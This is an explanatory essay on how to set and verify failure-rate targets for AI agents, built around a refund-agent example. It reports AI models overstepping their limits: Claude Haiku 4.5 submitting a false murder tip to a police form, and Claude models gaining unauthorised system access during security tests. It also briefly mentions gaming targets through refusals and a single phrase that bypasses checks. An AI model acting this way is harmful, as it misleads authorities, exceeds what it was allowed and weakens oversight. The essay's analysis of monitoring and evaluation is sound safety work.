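*ProcCtrlBench* shows that a detector can have the same problem despite good scores. Its detector for repeated steps found 85% of them with a precision of 0.86, meaning that 86% of its flags were correct. The precision was that high partly because around four in ten runs contained the defect. The published figures imply that the detector also flagged about 9% of the runs without it. If a detector with the same error rates checked refunds, and one refund in 10,000 was wrong, only about one flag in 1,000 would be correct.

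### Failures that nobody records

A check can only find failures in the logs it covers, and sometimes it finds them late. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide case* (2026), the police did not learn of the tip until Anthropic told them in October, 81 days after it was submitted. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them.

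Anyone calculating the agent's July failure rate in August would have counted its submission of a false murder tip as a good action. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the submission of a sensitive form among four kinds of misbehaviour and describes the real-world impact of the cases found so far as minimal. That is a fair description of the outcome, but the outcome was partly due to a spam filter. A false murder tip is a serious failure when graded by the harm that would normally follow.

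The refund agent would have the same problem if the retailer relied on complaints. Suppose 25 of the 50 wrong refunds are too small and 25 are too large. If 20 of the underpaid customers complain and one of the overpaid customers reports the error, the recorded rate is 42 per million, less than half the true rate. Because some reports arrive late, the retailer should wait a fixed time before calculating a month's rate, and revise it if more reports arrive afterwards.

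Searching the logs afterwards can also miss failures. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems during security tests. A search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of them but left out a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. The fourth case, from January, was in that set, which Anthropic found only after August, while gathering transcripts for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. The review found the same four cases and no others as severe.

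Finding all four again is some evidence that the wider search works. A search that caught only half of such cases would find all four about 6% of the time. But Anthropic already knew about these four when it designed the search, and the search may be worse at finding incidents that look different.

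## Setting the target from the harm that can be tolerated

Once the retailer can define a wrong refund and find most of them, it has to decide how many it will accept. It can start from the harm and divide:

target failure rate = failures the company can tolerate in a year ÷ opportunities for that failure in a year

Suppose a seriously wrong refund costs the retailer and its customers $200 on average, including staff time. Managers who would accept $10,000 of such losses a year can tolerate 50 wrong refunds, and 50 out of 500,000 is 1 in 10,000. Safety engineers use the same calculation. Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* reproduces the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) method, which divides the tolerable rate of hazardous events by the rate of demands on a safety system to get the highest acceptable probability of failure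 on demand.

The managers can check their $10,000 against the cost of preventing more errors. Cutting the wrong refunds from 50 to 5 would save $9,000 a year, which would not pay for another engineer. This reasoning works only for harm that money can compensate for, so it is little use to a hospital deciding how often an agent may show one patient's records to another patient.

Each grade of severity needs its own target:

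| Grade | Tolerable number a year | Target per refund |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 1,000 | 1 in 500 |
| Serious or severe | 50 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Severe alone | 0.5 (one every two years) | 1 in 1 million |

If 10 of the 50 wrong refunds were severe, the agent would meet the second target but miss the third by a factor of 20.

These targets are averages. An agent with a true failure rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 would exceed 50 serious errors in nearly half of all years by chance. If the managers will accept more than 50 in only one year in twenty, the average has to be about 40 errors a year, or 1 in 12,500 actions. This assumes that failures are independent, and a common-cause failure could produce a much worse year.

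### Fleet size and reversibility

If the retailer expands and the agent pays 5 million refunds a year, keeping the limit at 50 wrong refunds makes the target 1 in 100,000. But a retailer with ten times the sales can probably absorb ten times the losses, so it could tolerate 500 wrong refunds and keep the target at 1 in 10,000. The stricter target makes more sense for harms that don't shrink relative to the business, such as a leak of customers' card details. A vendor that supplies the same agent to 100 retailers may also want a stricter target than any of its customers, since one bad update would affect them all.

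Errors that staff can undo do less harm, so the company can tolerate more of them, but only if it notices them. In the earlier example of customer complaints, the retailer heard about only 21 of 50 wrong refunds. If staff corrected all 21 at no cost, 29 in every 50 errors would still do harm. The agent could then make 86 errors a year instead of 50, which gives a target of about 1 in 5,800. The corrected refunds still count as failures, because the target already allows for them.

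### Human review before payment

A reviewer who stops some of the wrong refunds before the money leaves has a larger effect:

target with review = target without review ÷ (1 − share of errors caught)

| Share of errors caught | Target per refund | Errors the agent may make in a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 | 50 |
| 50% | 1 in 5,000 | 100 |
| 90% | 1 in 1,000 | 500 |
| 99% | 1 in 100 | 5,000 |

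If reviewers catch 90% of the agent's errors, the agent can err ten times as often as it could without review, because 450 of its 500 errors never reach a customer. But if the reviewers actually catch only 70%, 150 wrong refunds get through, three times the limit.

Catching 90% may be optimistic. In its guidance for hazardous industrial sites, the British safety regulator HSE assumes that an operator in a well-designed system will fail to take the correct action one time in ten. If alarms, instructions and training are designed with exceptional care, it accepts a failure rate of 1 in 100 at best. Both figures are for people who have been alerted that something needs attention. Under the guidance, the response to each safety alarm should also be written down, simple, obvious and always the same.

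Refund reviewers would have no alarm to alert them to errors. They would see about 1,370 refunds a day, including one or two errors. At a minute per refund, the work would fill the day for three people. Each would find an error only about every second day, so they could easily start approving everything. The retailer should therefore plant known errors in the normal queue and measure how many the reviewers catch on a busy afternoon, rather than in a quiet trial with a stack of suspicious cases. For safety alarms, HSE similarly requires a plant to state and verify its operators' workload and performance.

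The reviewer's errors also have to be independent of the agent's. A reviewer who reads only the agent's summary of the case will miss whatever the agent left out, and one who uses the same outdated returns policy as the agent will approve the same mistakes. The catch rate can also fall as the agent improves, if the remaining errors are the subtle ones.

Running the language-model judge from the earlier example before payment could reduce the workload, because people would check only the seven or eight refunds it flagged each day. The judge catches 90% of wrong refunds. If people recognised 90% of the wrong refunds it flagged, the two checks together would catch 81%, and the target would be about 1 in 1,900.

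### Human baselines and error budgets

The retailer could require the agent to be at least as accurate as its staff, instead of starting from harm. Suppose an audit using the same definition of a wrong refund finds that staff get 1 in 500 seriously wrong, or 1,000 a year. If the retailer refused to use an agent until it reached 1 in 10,000, it would meanwhile keep a process with 20 times its target error rate. The comparison also shows managers the error rate they have been tolerating, perhaps without knowing it.

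But an agent with the same error rate as staff may not carry the same risk. Copies of one agent can all misread the same clause, whereas staff make different mistakes from one another. A person might also be less likely than an agent to send $20,000 for a $200 order, so the comparison has to cover each grade of severity. The baseline has to come from the retailer's own work. HSE's 1 in 10 is an assumption about plant operators and would be an absurd target for refunds.

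Software companies often use error budgets, which Google's site reliability engineers popularised. A team might promise that 99.99% of requests will succeed, which leaves 0.01% as its budget for failures. It can release changes freely while the budget lasts, but has to work on reliability once it runs out. The refund agent's budget of 50 errors a year comes to about four a month. If new instructions caused 15 in a week, the team would stop making changes until it had found the reason.

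An error budget is useful because it settles in advance what happens when the agent misses its target, but the team still needs a basis for choosing that target. It also matters what the team counts. In his guest post for VentureBeat, Mungel suggests measures that include successful tool calls and correctly formatted output. But most failed runs can end without an explicit tool error, as the ThinkingBox results showed, so those two measures could stay high long after wrong refunds had used up their budget. Tolerating errors until a budget runs out also suits slow web pages better than payments to strangers, so the retailer should investigate every severe error, however much of the budget is left.

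### Safety integrity levels

The general standard for electronic safety systems is IEC 61508, whose first part is IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010). It has four safety integrity levels, or SILs, with the ranges that Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels* lists:

| Level | Probability of failure per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
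|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Engineers choose the level for each application based on the harm a failure could cause, since the standard doesn't prescribe one. An IEC guide (2004) gives the example of a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover. Lifting the cover by 5 mm must stop the blade within a second. The reliability required of this mechanism depends on whether a failure would bruise the operator's hand or cut it off, and on how often someone lifts the cover.

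SIL 4 covers target failure probabilities from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ per demand, and 10⁻⁵ is the lowest target the standard permits for a single safety system. Rabanser and colleagues misstate the SIL 4 requirement as a failure probability below 10⁻⁵.

The per-demand column is for systems that have to act no more than about once a year, such as an emergency shutdown. The refund agent acts 57 times an hour, so its target belongs in the hourly column. At 1 wrong refund in 10,000, it would make 0.0057 wrong refunds an hour, about 570 times too many even for SIL 1. A reader could easily use the per-demand column by mistake and place the same target at the boundary between SIL 3 and SIL 4. A wrong refund injures nobody, so the retailer does not need to meet SIL 1, but a vendor who advertised "SIL 3 refunds" would be misleading its customers.

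The standard's treatment of design faults may be its most useful part for agents. IEC accepts that the probability of systematic failures, which come from faults in design or specification rather than random wear, cannot in general be quantified. Engineers may claim that a system meets its target if they have followed all the standard's requirements for avoiding and controlling such faults. An agent that misreads the returns policy has a systematic fault in this sense, so a low failure rate in tests would not by itself qualify it for a SIL.

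### One catastrophic failure per billion flight hours

Aviation's target of one per billion flight hours for each catastrophic failure condition also came from dividing up a tolerable amount of harm. According to *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, British officials derived it for Concorde in the 1960s. They put severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that failures of aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. That left one per 10 million hours for systems. Adding up every hazard proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of that rate.

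So the figure applies to each failure condition, not to the whole aircraft. The FAA allows less harmful failures to happen more often, up to once per 10 million hours for a condition that could seriously injure or kill a few people, and once per 100,000 hours for one that significantly reduces safety margins.

The target is also supposed to mean that a failure will never happen in the life of an entire aircraft type, but whether that holds depends on the size of the fleet. If 1,000 aircraft each fly 90,000 hours, a failure rate at the limit gives an expected 0.09 failures across the fleet. With 10,000 aircraft, the expected number is 0.9.

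The retailer could copy the method by listing ten ways for a refund to go seriously wrong and allowing each five errors a year, or 10 per million refunds. It would gain more from another FAA rule, that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable the failure is. An ordinary program could block any refund that exceeds the order total or goes to a card the customer didn't use. A large overpayment would then require both the agent and the program to fail. If the agent attempted a large overpayment in 1 in 10,000 refunds and the program independently missed 1 in 100 of these, large overpayments would occur in 1 in 1 million refunds, the rate the retailer wanted.

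### The claim that autonomy needs three to five nines

Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan suggest a general threshold in *New Paper*, a blog post about their reliability study. They use "accuracy" for how often an agent fails and "reliability" for the nature of its failures, such as whether anyone can predict them. For high-stakes autonomous work, they think accuracy has to reach 99.9% to 99.999% before reliability stops being a separate concern, so 99% isn't enough if the errors are unpredictable. They didn't think agents based on language models were on track to reach that range. In March 2026, they and two colleagues repeated the figures in Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, adding that no current agent came close.

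One possible reply, raised in the post, is that agents would reach 100% in three years if reliability scores kept rising in a straight line. Rabanser and colleagues reject this because they expect each tenfold cut in failures to be as hard as the one before, much as Karpathy does. But their premise allows fast progress. If each nine takes the same effort, developers who keep up that effort will add nines at a steady pace, and faster if they increase it.

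METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives some support to the optimists. METR measures the length of the tasks, in human working time, that an agent can complete at a given success rate. The trends at 50% and 80% success are very similar, so METR expects a similar trend at higher rates. It doesn't report a 99% figure because that would require many more tasks, and much shorter ones, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Going from 80% to 99.99% is a long extrapolation. *On Economics of A(S)I Agents* describes two models of agents' success that fit the available data about equally well but differ dramatically at the extremes, where there are few measurements, so the data don't yet show who is right.

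Princeton University's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists accuracies of 62.8% and 79.5% on the study's two benchmarks, both below one nine (90%). The refund agent might do much better on its easy cases. Agents that configure computer networks also fall far short of their target. *ANI-Gamut*, a benchmark published in September 2026, sets that target at five nines, or about one run in 100,000 that damages an existing service, and finds no current system near it.

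It is less clear that three to five nines is the right range. For the refund agent, it would mean between 5 and 500 wrong refunds a year, and the target of 50 falls in the middle. But the retailer needs less than three nines for minor errors and six for severe ones. The five nines in *ANI-Gamut* come from telecoms, where they traditionally mean about five minutes of downtime a year, and there is no obvious reason for the tolerable share of damaging runs to be the same. The range is a reasonable first guess for a company that hasn't yet worked out how much harm its failures do.

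Human review also lowers the reliability the agent needs. The Princeton researchers distinguish automation, where the agent's output takes effect directly, from augmentation, where a person approves it first. They think moderate reliability may be enough for augmentation. In the refund example, the agent needs one fewer nine of reliability if the reviewer catches 90% of errors, and about half a nine less if the reviewer catches 70%. The researchers also consider undo mechanisms especially important in automation, since nobody is there to stop an error before it takes effect.

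### Conventions, averages and gaming

Judged by harm, the Six Sigma figure of 3.4 defects per million is too strict for serious errors and too lax for severe ones. Reducing serious errors from 100 per million to 3.4 would prevent about 48 wrong refunds a year and save less than $10,000. For severe errors, 3.4 per million is more than three times the rate the retailer can tolerate. The figure is also below 10 per million, the lowest target IEC 61508 sets for a single safety system that acts on demand.

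An average can hide severe failures even when it weights them by harm. Rabanser and colleagues calculate a safety score by multiplying the share of tasks with a violation by the average severity, and subtracting the result from 1. A medium violation has a severity of 0.5 and a high one 1. According to Arachne Mag's *AI's Reliability Gap*, GPT-5.5 committed medium- to high-severity violations on 6% of tasks. The formula gives this a score between 0.94 and 0.97, which looks excellent even though the agent breaks an important rule in about one task out of 17. *ANI-Gamut* instead reports the share of runs with no damage at all, and has a separate label for a "dangerous success", in which the agent sets up the new service but breaks an old one.

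Any target also gives people a reason to game it. The refund agent's developers could pad the denominator, have the agent refuse difficult cases, argue that a $5 error was really $4.99, or spend less time looking for errors. To prevent this, people whose bonuses don't depend on the result should grade a fixed number of refunds every month.

The FAA does not accept a calculated rate of one failure per billion hours as sufficient if experience indicates that the failure can occur, and it says its figures are not accident-rate goals. Likewise, if the refund agent sends $20,000 to a stranger, the retailer should find out why, even in a year when the agent makes only 30 other mistakes.

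## From one action to a whole task

An agent that gets 99% of its actions right will finish only about a third of the tasks that take 100 actions. If each action fails with probability *p*, and a single failure spoils the task, the chance of at least one failure in *m* actions is

chance that the task fails = 1 − (1 − p)^m

The table gives the chance that the whole task succeeds:

| Failure rate per action | 10 actions | 20 actions | 100 actions | 1,000 actions |
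|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90.4% | 81.8% | 36.6% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99.0% | 98.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.0% | 90.5% |
| 5 per million | 99.995% | 99.99% | 99.95% | 99.5% |

When failures are rare, a task with *m* actions, each failing with probability *p*, has roughly an *m* times *p* chance of failing. The refund agent makes 20 tool calls per case. If any wrong call spoiled the refund, the agent could make at most 5 errors per million calls and still meet its target of 1 wrong refund in 10,000, which is stricter than five nines (10 errors per million).

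The same arithmetic gives the longest task an agent can manage. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) calculates this length by dividing the logarithm of the desired success rate by the logarithm of the accuracy per step. An agent with 99% accuracy per step has a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task, and one with 99.9% accuracy has the same chance of completing a 693-step task. A test of single steps would show a difference of only 0.9 percentage points between them.

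All of this assumes that every action is equally likely to fail, that failures are independent, and that the agent never repairs a mistake.

### Unequal rates, repairs and bad examples

Differences in failure rate between a task's actions have little effect on the task's success rate if the average stays the same. If a task has 20 actions with an average failure rate of 1%, it succeeds 81.8% of the time when every action fails at that rate, and 80% of the time when one action fails 20% of the time and the others never fail.

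Differences between tasks matter much more. Suppose an agent never fails on half of its tasks and fails on 2% of the steps in the other half. Its average is still 1% per step, but it completes 57% of its 100-step tasks instead of 37%, because more of its errors occur in tasks that have already failed. The refund agent probably works like this, with mostly routine cases and a few that involve a clause it tends to misread.

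Repairing errors can matter even more. If each of the refund agent's 18 lookups failed once in 1,000 times and no errors were repaired, the lookups alone would spoil about 8,900 refunds a year. If the agent noticed and repaired 99% of those errors before paying, they would spoil about 90. A developer can therefore gain as much by teaching the agent to check its work as by reducing the failure rate of every lookup from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000. Errors in the payment itself can't be repaired this way, because the agent can't take the money back.

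There is decent evidence that agents repair errors. Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually recovered from bad calls in the ServiceNow tests described earlier. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) read transcripts of failed runs and found that newer models were much better than an early GPT-4 agent at adapting to a mistake instead of repeating it. But agents still struggled where the environment gave no clear feedback. A refund of the wrong amount produces no error message, so an agent is likely to miss it.

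One error can also make later errors more likely. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needed no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a list of words, each paired with a number, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but even the best model in this part of the study, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

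To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, an effect they call self-conditioning. A likely cause is that training teaches a model to continue a text in the way it has been going, and a text full of mistakes usually continues with more. Larger models were more accurate after long histories without errors, but errors in the history still made them less accurate.

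Qwen3's thinking models, which reason at length before answering, did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. They didn't refer back to those answers in their reasoning. The best thinking model, GPT-5, could add 2,176 numbers in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy, which implies about one error per 10,000 additions if the rate was constant. Most agents now run on thinking models, so self-conditioning may be a smaller problem than it was, though adding numbers is much simpler than office work.

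Self-conditioning doesn't change the chance of completing a task with no errors, because it starts only after the first error, but it makes the consequences of that error worse. An agent that has just misread a delivery record may be less likely to notice the mistake, and one that handles several customers in the same conversation may carry a mistake from one customer to the next. In the study, removing the earlier turns reduced self-conditioning, while asking models to check their own answers did not fully solve it. Starting each refund case with an empty history is therefore sensible.

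### Failures per minute of human work

Counting steps is awkward when agents choose their own, so some researchers measure a task by how long a person would need to do it. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of that human time. This is the compounding formula with minutes in place of actions. The agent then has a half-life, which is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If its half-life is one hour, it completes a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks.

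The half-life is the same thing as METR's 50% time horizon, the length of task at which an agent succeeds half the time. The horizon for any other success rate *s* follows from it:

horizon at s = horizon at 50% × ln(s) ÷ ln(0.5)

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the longest 50% horizon of any public model at 27 hours. On Ord's model, that agent would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 8.7 hours and 99% on tasks of about 23 minutes. Each further nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the task length by about ten.

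METR's published 80% horizons are shorter than this. A constant failure rate implies an 80% horizon about a third as long as the 50% horizon, but Kwa and colleagues found that it was only a quarter to a sixth as long. METR's figures for GPT-5, which tdo (2025) quotes in *tdko's Shortform*, were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, where Ord's model predicts 44 minutes. If the ratios Kwa and colleagues found apply to the 27-hour model, its 80% horizon is between 4.5 and 6.8 hours. There is no published 99% horizon to check.

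In February 2026, Ord dropped the constant rate. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who had fitted a Weibull curve to METR's data. A Weibull curve has an extra parameter for whether the failure rate rises or falls over time:

success rate at length t = exp(−(t ÷ scale)^k)

If *k* is 1, the rate is constant, and if *k* is below 1, it falls as the task goes on. Hamilton's estimates of *k* for AI agents clustered around 0.6. For a given 50% horizon, a falling rate means that more of the failures happen on short tasks, so the 99% horizon is shorter than it would be with a constant rate.

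METR itself fits a logistic curve to the logarithm of task length. Hamilton found that it fits slightly better than the Weibull. For a 50% horizon of 27 hours, the three curves give these horizons:

| Success rate | Constant rate | Weibull, k = 0.6 | Logistic, with the 80% horizon a fifth of the 50% one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 4.1 hours | 5.4 hours |
| 90% | 4.1 hours | 1.2 hours | 2.1 hours |
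| 99% | 23 minutes | 1.4 minutes | 8 minutes |
| 99.99% | 14 seconds | 0.04 seconds | 2 seconds |

The last row is absurd, since no task takes a person 0.04 seconds, but 99.99% is the success rate the retailer wants. If a refund case takes a member of staff six minutes, an agent with a 27-hour horizon would make about 1,300 wrong refunds a year on the constant-rate curve, 4,000 on the logistic and 12,000 on the Weibull. These figures aren't forecasts, because METR's tasks are mostly software engineering, and refunds may be far easier than software tasks that take a person the same time. But the retailer can't use a time horizon to establish a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, or even to estimate the rate to the right order of magnitude. Ord similarly calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". In the fits he discusses, the Weibull's 99% horizon was a twentieth of the logistic's.

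The 27 hours is uncertain too. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates that a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would also change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Real work may be much harder than METR's tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that estimates based on METR's horizons at 80% success are 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI found in its own internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's.

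### Does the failure rate really fall during a task?

Hamilton's curve doesn't show that an agent gets safer as it works, a problem Ord had already noted in a 2025 footnote. If some tasks are harder than others, the hard ones mostly fail early, so the longer tasks that succeed are disproportionately easy. The overall failure rate then appears to fall with length, even though the rate within each task is constant.

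Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the two explanations can produce exactly the same curve, so no amount of this type of data can distinguish them. Even a failure rate that rises during each task can produce that curve. But running the same task twice can help. If the failure rate is constant within a task, succeeding twice at a one-hour task should be as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task of the same kind. If succeeding twice at the one-hour task is more likely, the failure rate probably rises as the task goes on.

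Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found no sign of a falling rate for any model. In the older of METR's two data sets, double successes were too common for a constant or falling rate for all five leading models. The newer data set is less clear. The result held for three of the five leading models that Zhao could test using runs started at different times, but for none of the leading models when he used only tasks that METR had timed with real people. Another explanation is that difficulty grows faster than the time a person needs. Finding out which is right would require testing agents on the same task cut to several lengths.

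The time a task takes a person is a rough measure of how hard it is for an AI model. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were about equally hard for AI models. If the chance of failure per minute were constant, the 30-minute tasks would have had about 15 times the risk. Nguyen and Fithian also found, as Zhao reports, that when a model attempted the same task several times, the runs all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. METR reports a similar pattern for GPT-5, which always solved about a third of the tasks near the limit of its ability, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

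So success depends more on which task the agent gets than on a chance error halfway through. The retailer therefore has reason to look for the kinds of refund that the agent always gets wrong before trying to make every step slightly more reliable. It also helps that the 500,000 refunds are separate tasks. METR makes the same point about mathematics, where solving 1,000 one-hour problems is a one-hour task done 1,000 times, and a mistake in one doesn't spoil the others.

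### Taking a vote

Engineers have long built reliable systems from unreliable parts by duplicating them. Patel and colleagues apply the idea to agents. To count its models' votes at each step, their Six Sigma Agent groups the answers that mean the same thing and picks one from the largest group. With *n* voters who each err with probability *p*, independently, the chance that most of them are wrong is

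chance of a wrong majority = Σ C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n−k), for every k greater than n ÷ 2

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* voters out of *n*. If each voter is wrong 5% of the time, five voters produce a wrong majority 0.116% of the time. Thirteen voters get the rate down to about 1 per million, below the Six Sigma figure of 3.4.

Patel and colleagues present 3.4 DPMO as a result of their evaluation, but they explain in their appendix that the DPMO figures follow directly from this formula. The figure was therefore calculated, and not very carefully, since the formula gives 1.0 for 13 voters. The system also doesn't normally use 13 voters. It starts with five and adds more only when the vote is close, which happened for about 11% of actions. Under the published rule, four matching votes out of five are enough to decide an action. With a 5% error rate, at least four of the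 five voters are wrong about 30 times in a million. If those voters give the same wrong answer, as they always would on a yes-or-no question such as whether a customer is owed a refund, the system could not reach 3.4 DPMO.

Shared errors are a bigger problem. Suppose a tenth of each voter's errors come from something that misleads them all, such as an ambiguous sentence in the returns policy. The voters are then all wrong together 0.5% of the time, or 5,000 times in a million, and no number of voters can bring the error rate below that.

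| Share of errors that strike every voter | Wrong decisions per million, 5 voters | Wrong decisions per million, 13 voters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,160 | 1 |
| 1% | 1,650 | 500 |
| 10% | 6,000 | 5,000 |

Patel and colleagues measured the correlation between voters' errors, where 0 means that errors are unrelated and 1 that they always coincide. It was 0.42 for repeated runs of one model, 0.18 when they varied the temperature, and about 0.08 for models from different companies. At a correlation of 0.08, their equation for correlated errors gives about 4,000 wrong decisions per million. Reaching 3.4 per million with 13 voters would require a correlation below about 0.00005. They consider 0.08 comfortably low because their formula for the tolerable correlation mistakenly gives 1 minus the right answer, which leads them to calculate that 11 voters can tolerate a correlation of 0.99.

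The figure of 4,000 depends on the assumption that all the voters make each shared error. If some actions are instead just harder than others for all the voters, the same correlation of 0.08 gives roughly 1,900 wrong decisions per million with 13 voters, using a beta-binomial distribution, a standard model for this. Both figures are hundreds of times the advertised rate.

Other measurements suggest that using different companies' models doesn't guarantee independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that on one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Errors were more highly correlated among the more accurate models. Sinha and colleagues also tried majority voting on their running totals, and it allowed only slightly longer tasks.

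Voting can even increase the error rate. If the model misreads a particular clause 60% of the time, a vote among 13 copies is wrong 77% of the time and takes 13 times as much compute.

Still, voting has worked on a very long task at least once. In an experiment called MAKER, which Meyerson and colleagues describe in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), a system built on a small model solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 discs, making all 1,048,575 moves correctly. To have a 50% chance of doing that, it would need an error rate below 0.7 per million moves.

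Several things made this possible. Each call to the model proposed a single move and received only the strategy, the current position and the previous move, so the model had no long history of mistakes to imitate. For each move, the system collected answers until one was three votes ahead. It discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, because these were signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. The puzzle was also ideal for voting. The prompt supplied a strategy that works, every position has one correct next move, and a wrong vote doesn't change the position because no disc moves until the vote is over.

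Some of the refund agent's work is like that. Several models could each work out the amount due from the same order and policy, and the agent could pay once they agreed. But the voters depend on the records they are given. If the agent pulls up the wrong order, all 13 will arrive at the wrong refund even though their calculations are correct. Voting is most useful against random errors. The retailer should measure how often its voters are wrong together on its own cases before it relies on any reliability figure from the formula.

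### When failure takes several steps

Compounding helps the retailer when harm requires several failures. Suppose a thief who wants another customer's refund has to get past four checks: prove the order is theirs, show that the parcel never arrived, obtain an exception to the time limit, and have the money sent to a new card. If the agent wrongly passes each check 5% of the time, independently, a single attempt gets past all four about 6 times in a million. The thief can try again, though, so the risk then depends on the consequences of a failed attempt.

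*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) works this out for tests of dangerous capabilities. Evaluators sometimes want to know whether an agent could complete a harmful project, such as setting up its own infrastructure. Complete successes are too rare to measure directly, so the evaluators divide the project into milestones and run the agent a few times from the start of each one. Even if it never succeeds in these runs, in use it may make many attempts at each milestone and keep some of its progress when it fails.

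In one example, an agent fails all ten attempts at each of four milestones. The evaluators want 97.5% confidence that its chance of completing the whole project is no more than 1%. If its chance of success were 8.8% at every milestone, all 40 attempts would still fail 2.5% of the time, so the evaluators have to allow for a rate that high.

If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, it needs four successes in a row. At 8.8% each, the chance of that is about 6 in 100,000 from any given starting point. A sequence of 169 attempts has 166 places where such a run could start, so the total chance is just under 1%, and the record of 40 failures covers 169 attempts. A computer-assisted calculation extends this to 185. If the agent instead keeps every milestone it has passed, it needs only four successes in total, with any number of failures in between. The chance of getting them is about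 0.8% within 10 attempts but exceeds 1% within 11, so the same record covers only 10 attempts.

An attempt here means one try at one milestone, not a run at the whole project.

The retailer could use this when designing the agent. If the agent closes a suspicious case and discards everything in it, the thief has to start again from the first check. If it writes "identity confirmed" in the customer's file, the thief can return the next day and start at the second. The amount of testing needed also depends on how much progress is saved. When the risk is low, covering 16 times as many attempts takes about twice as many tests if every failure resets the process, four times as many if progress is saved halfway, and 16 times as many if all of it is saved.

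These guarantees assume that the chance of success at each milestone in real use is never higher than it was in the tests, whatever has happened before. The tests can't check this assumption, and it isn't enough for it to hold on average. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give the example of a hidden factor that determines at the outset whether every attempt in a campaign will succeed or fail. If it makes them succeed in 1% of campaigns, tests of single milestones will show a 1% success rate. Multiplying the rates for two milestones gives a 1 in 10,000 chance of completing both, but the true chance is 1 in 100. A thief who finds one sentence that makes the refund agent drop all its checks would have the same advantage, and ten tests of each check with ordinary messages would probably not reveal it.

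## How many trials it takes to verify a rate

Suppose the retailer's target is 1 seriously wrong refund in 10,000, and it finds no failures when it tests its agent on 1,000 refund cases with known correct outcomes. This is only weak evidence that the agent meets the target, because an agent with ten times the target failure rate would still have a 37% chance of no failures in 1,000 cases.

### What a clean record rules out

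If an agent fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent, then

chance of no failures in n trials = (1 − p)^n

To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below *p*, testers need so many trials that an agent with that rate would have a clean record only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for *n* gives

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 ÷ p

because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, when *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p. The same result gives the rule of three: after *n* clean trials, the upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3 ÷ n. The retailer's 1,000 clean cases therefore rule out only rates above about 1 in 330.

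| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials, 95% confidence | Clean trials, 99% confidence | Time the agent takes to pay that many refunds (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 | 5 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 2 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 3 weeks |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 460,515 | 7 months |
| 1 in 1 million | 2,995,731 | 4,605,168 | 6 years |

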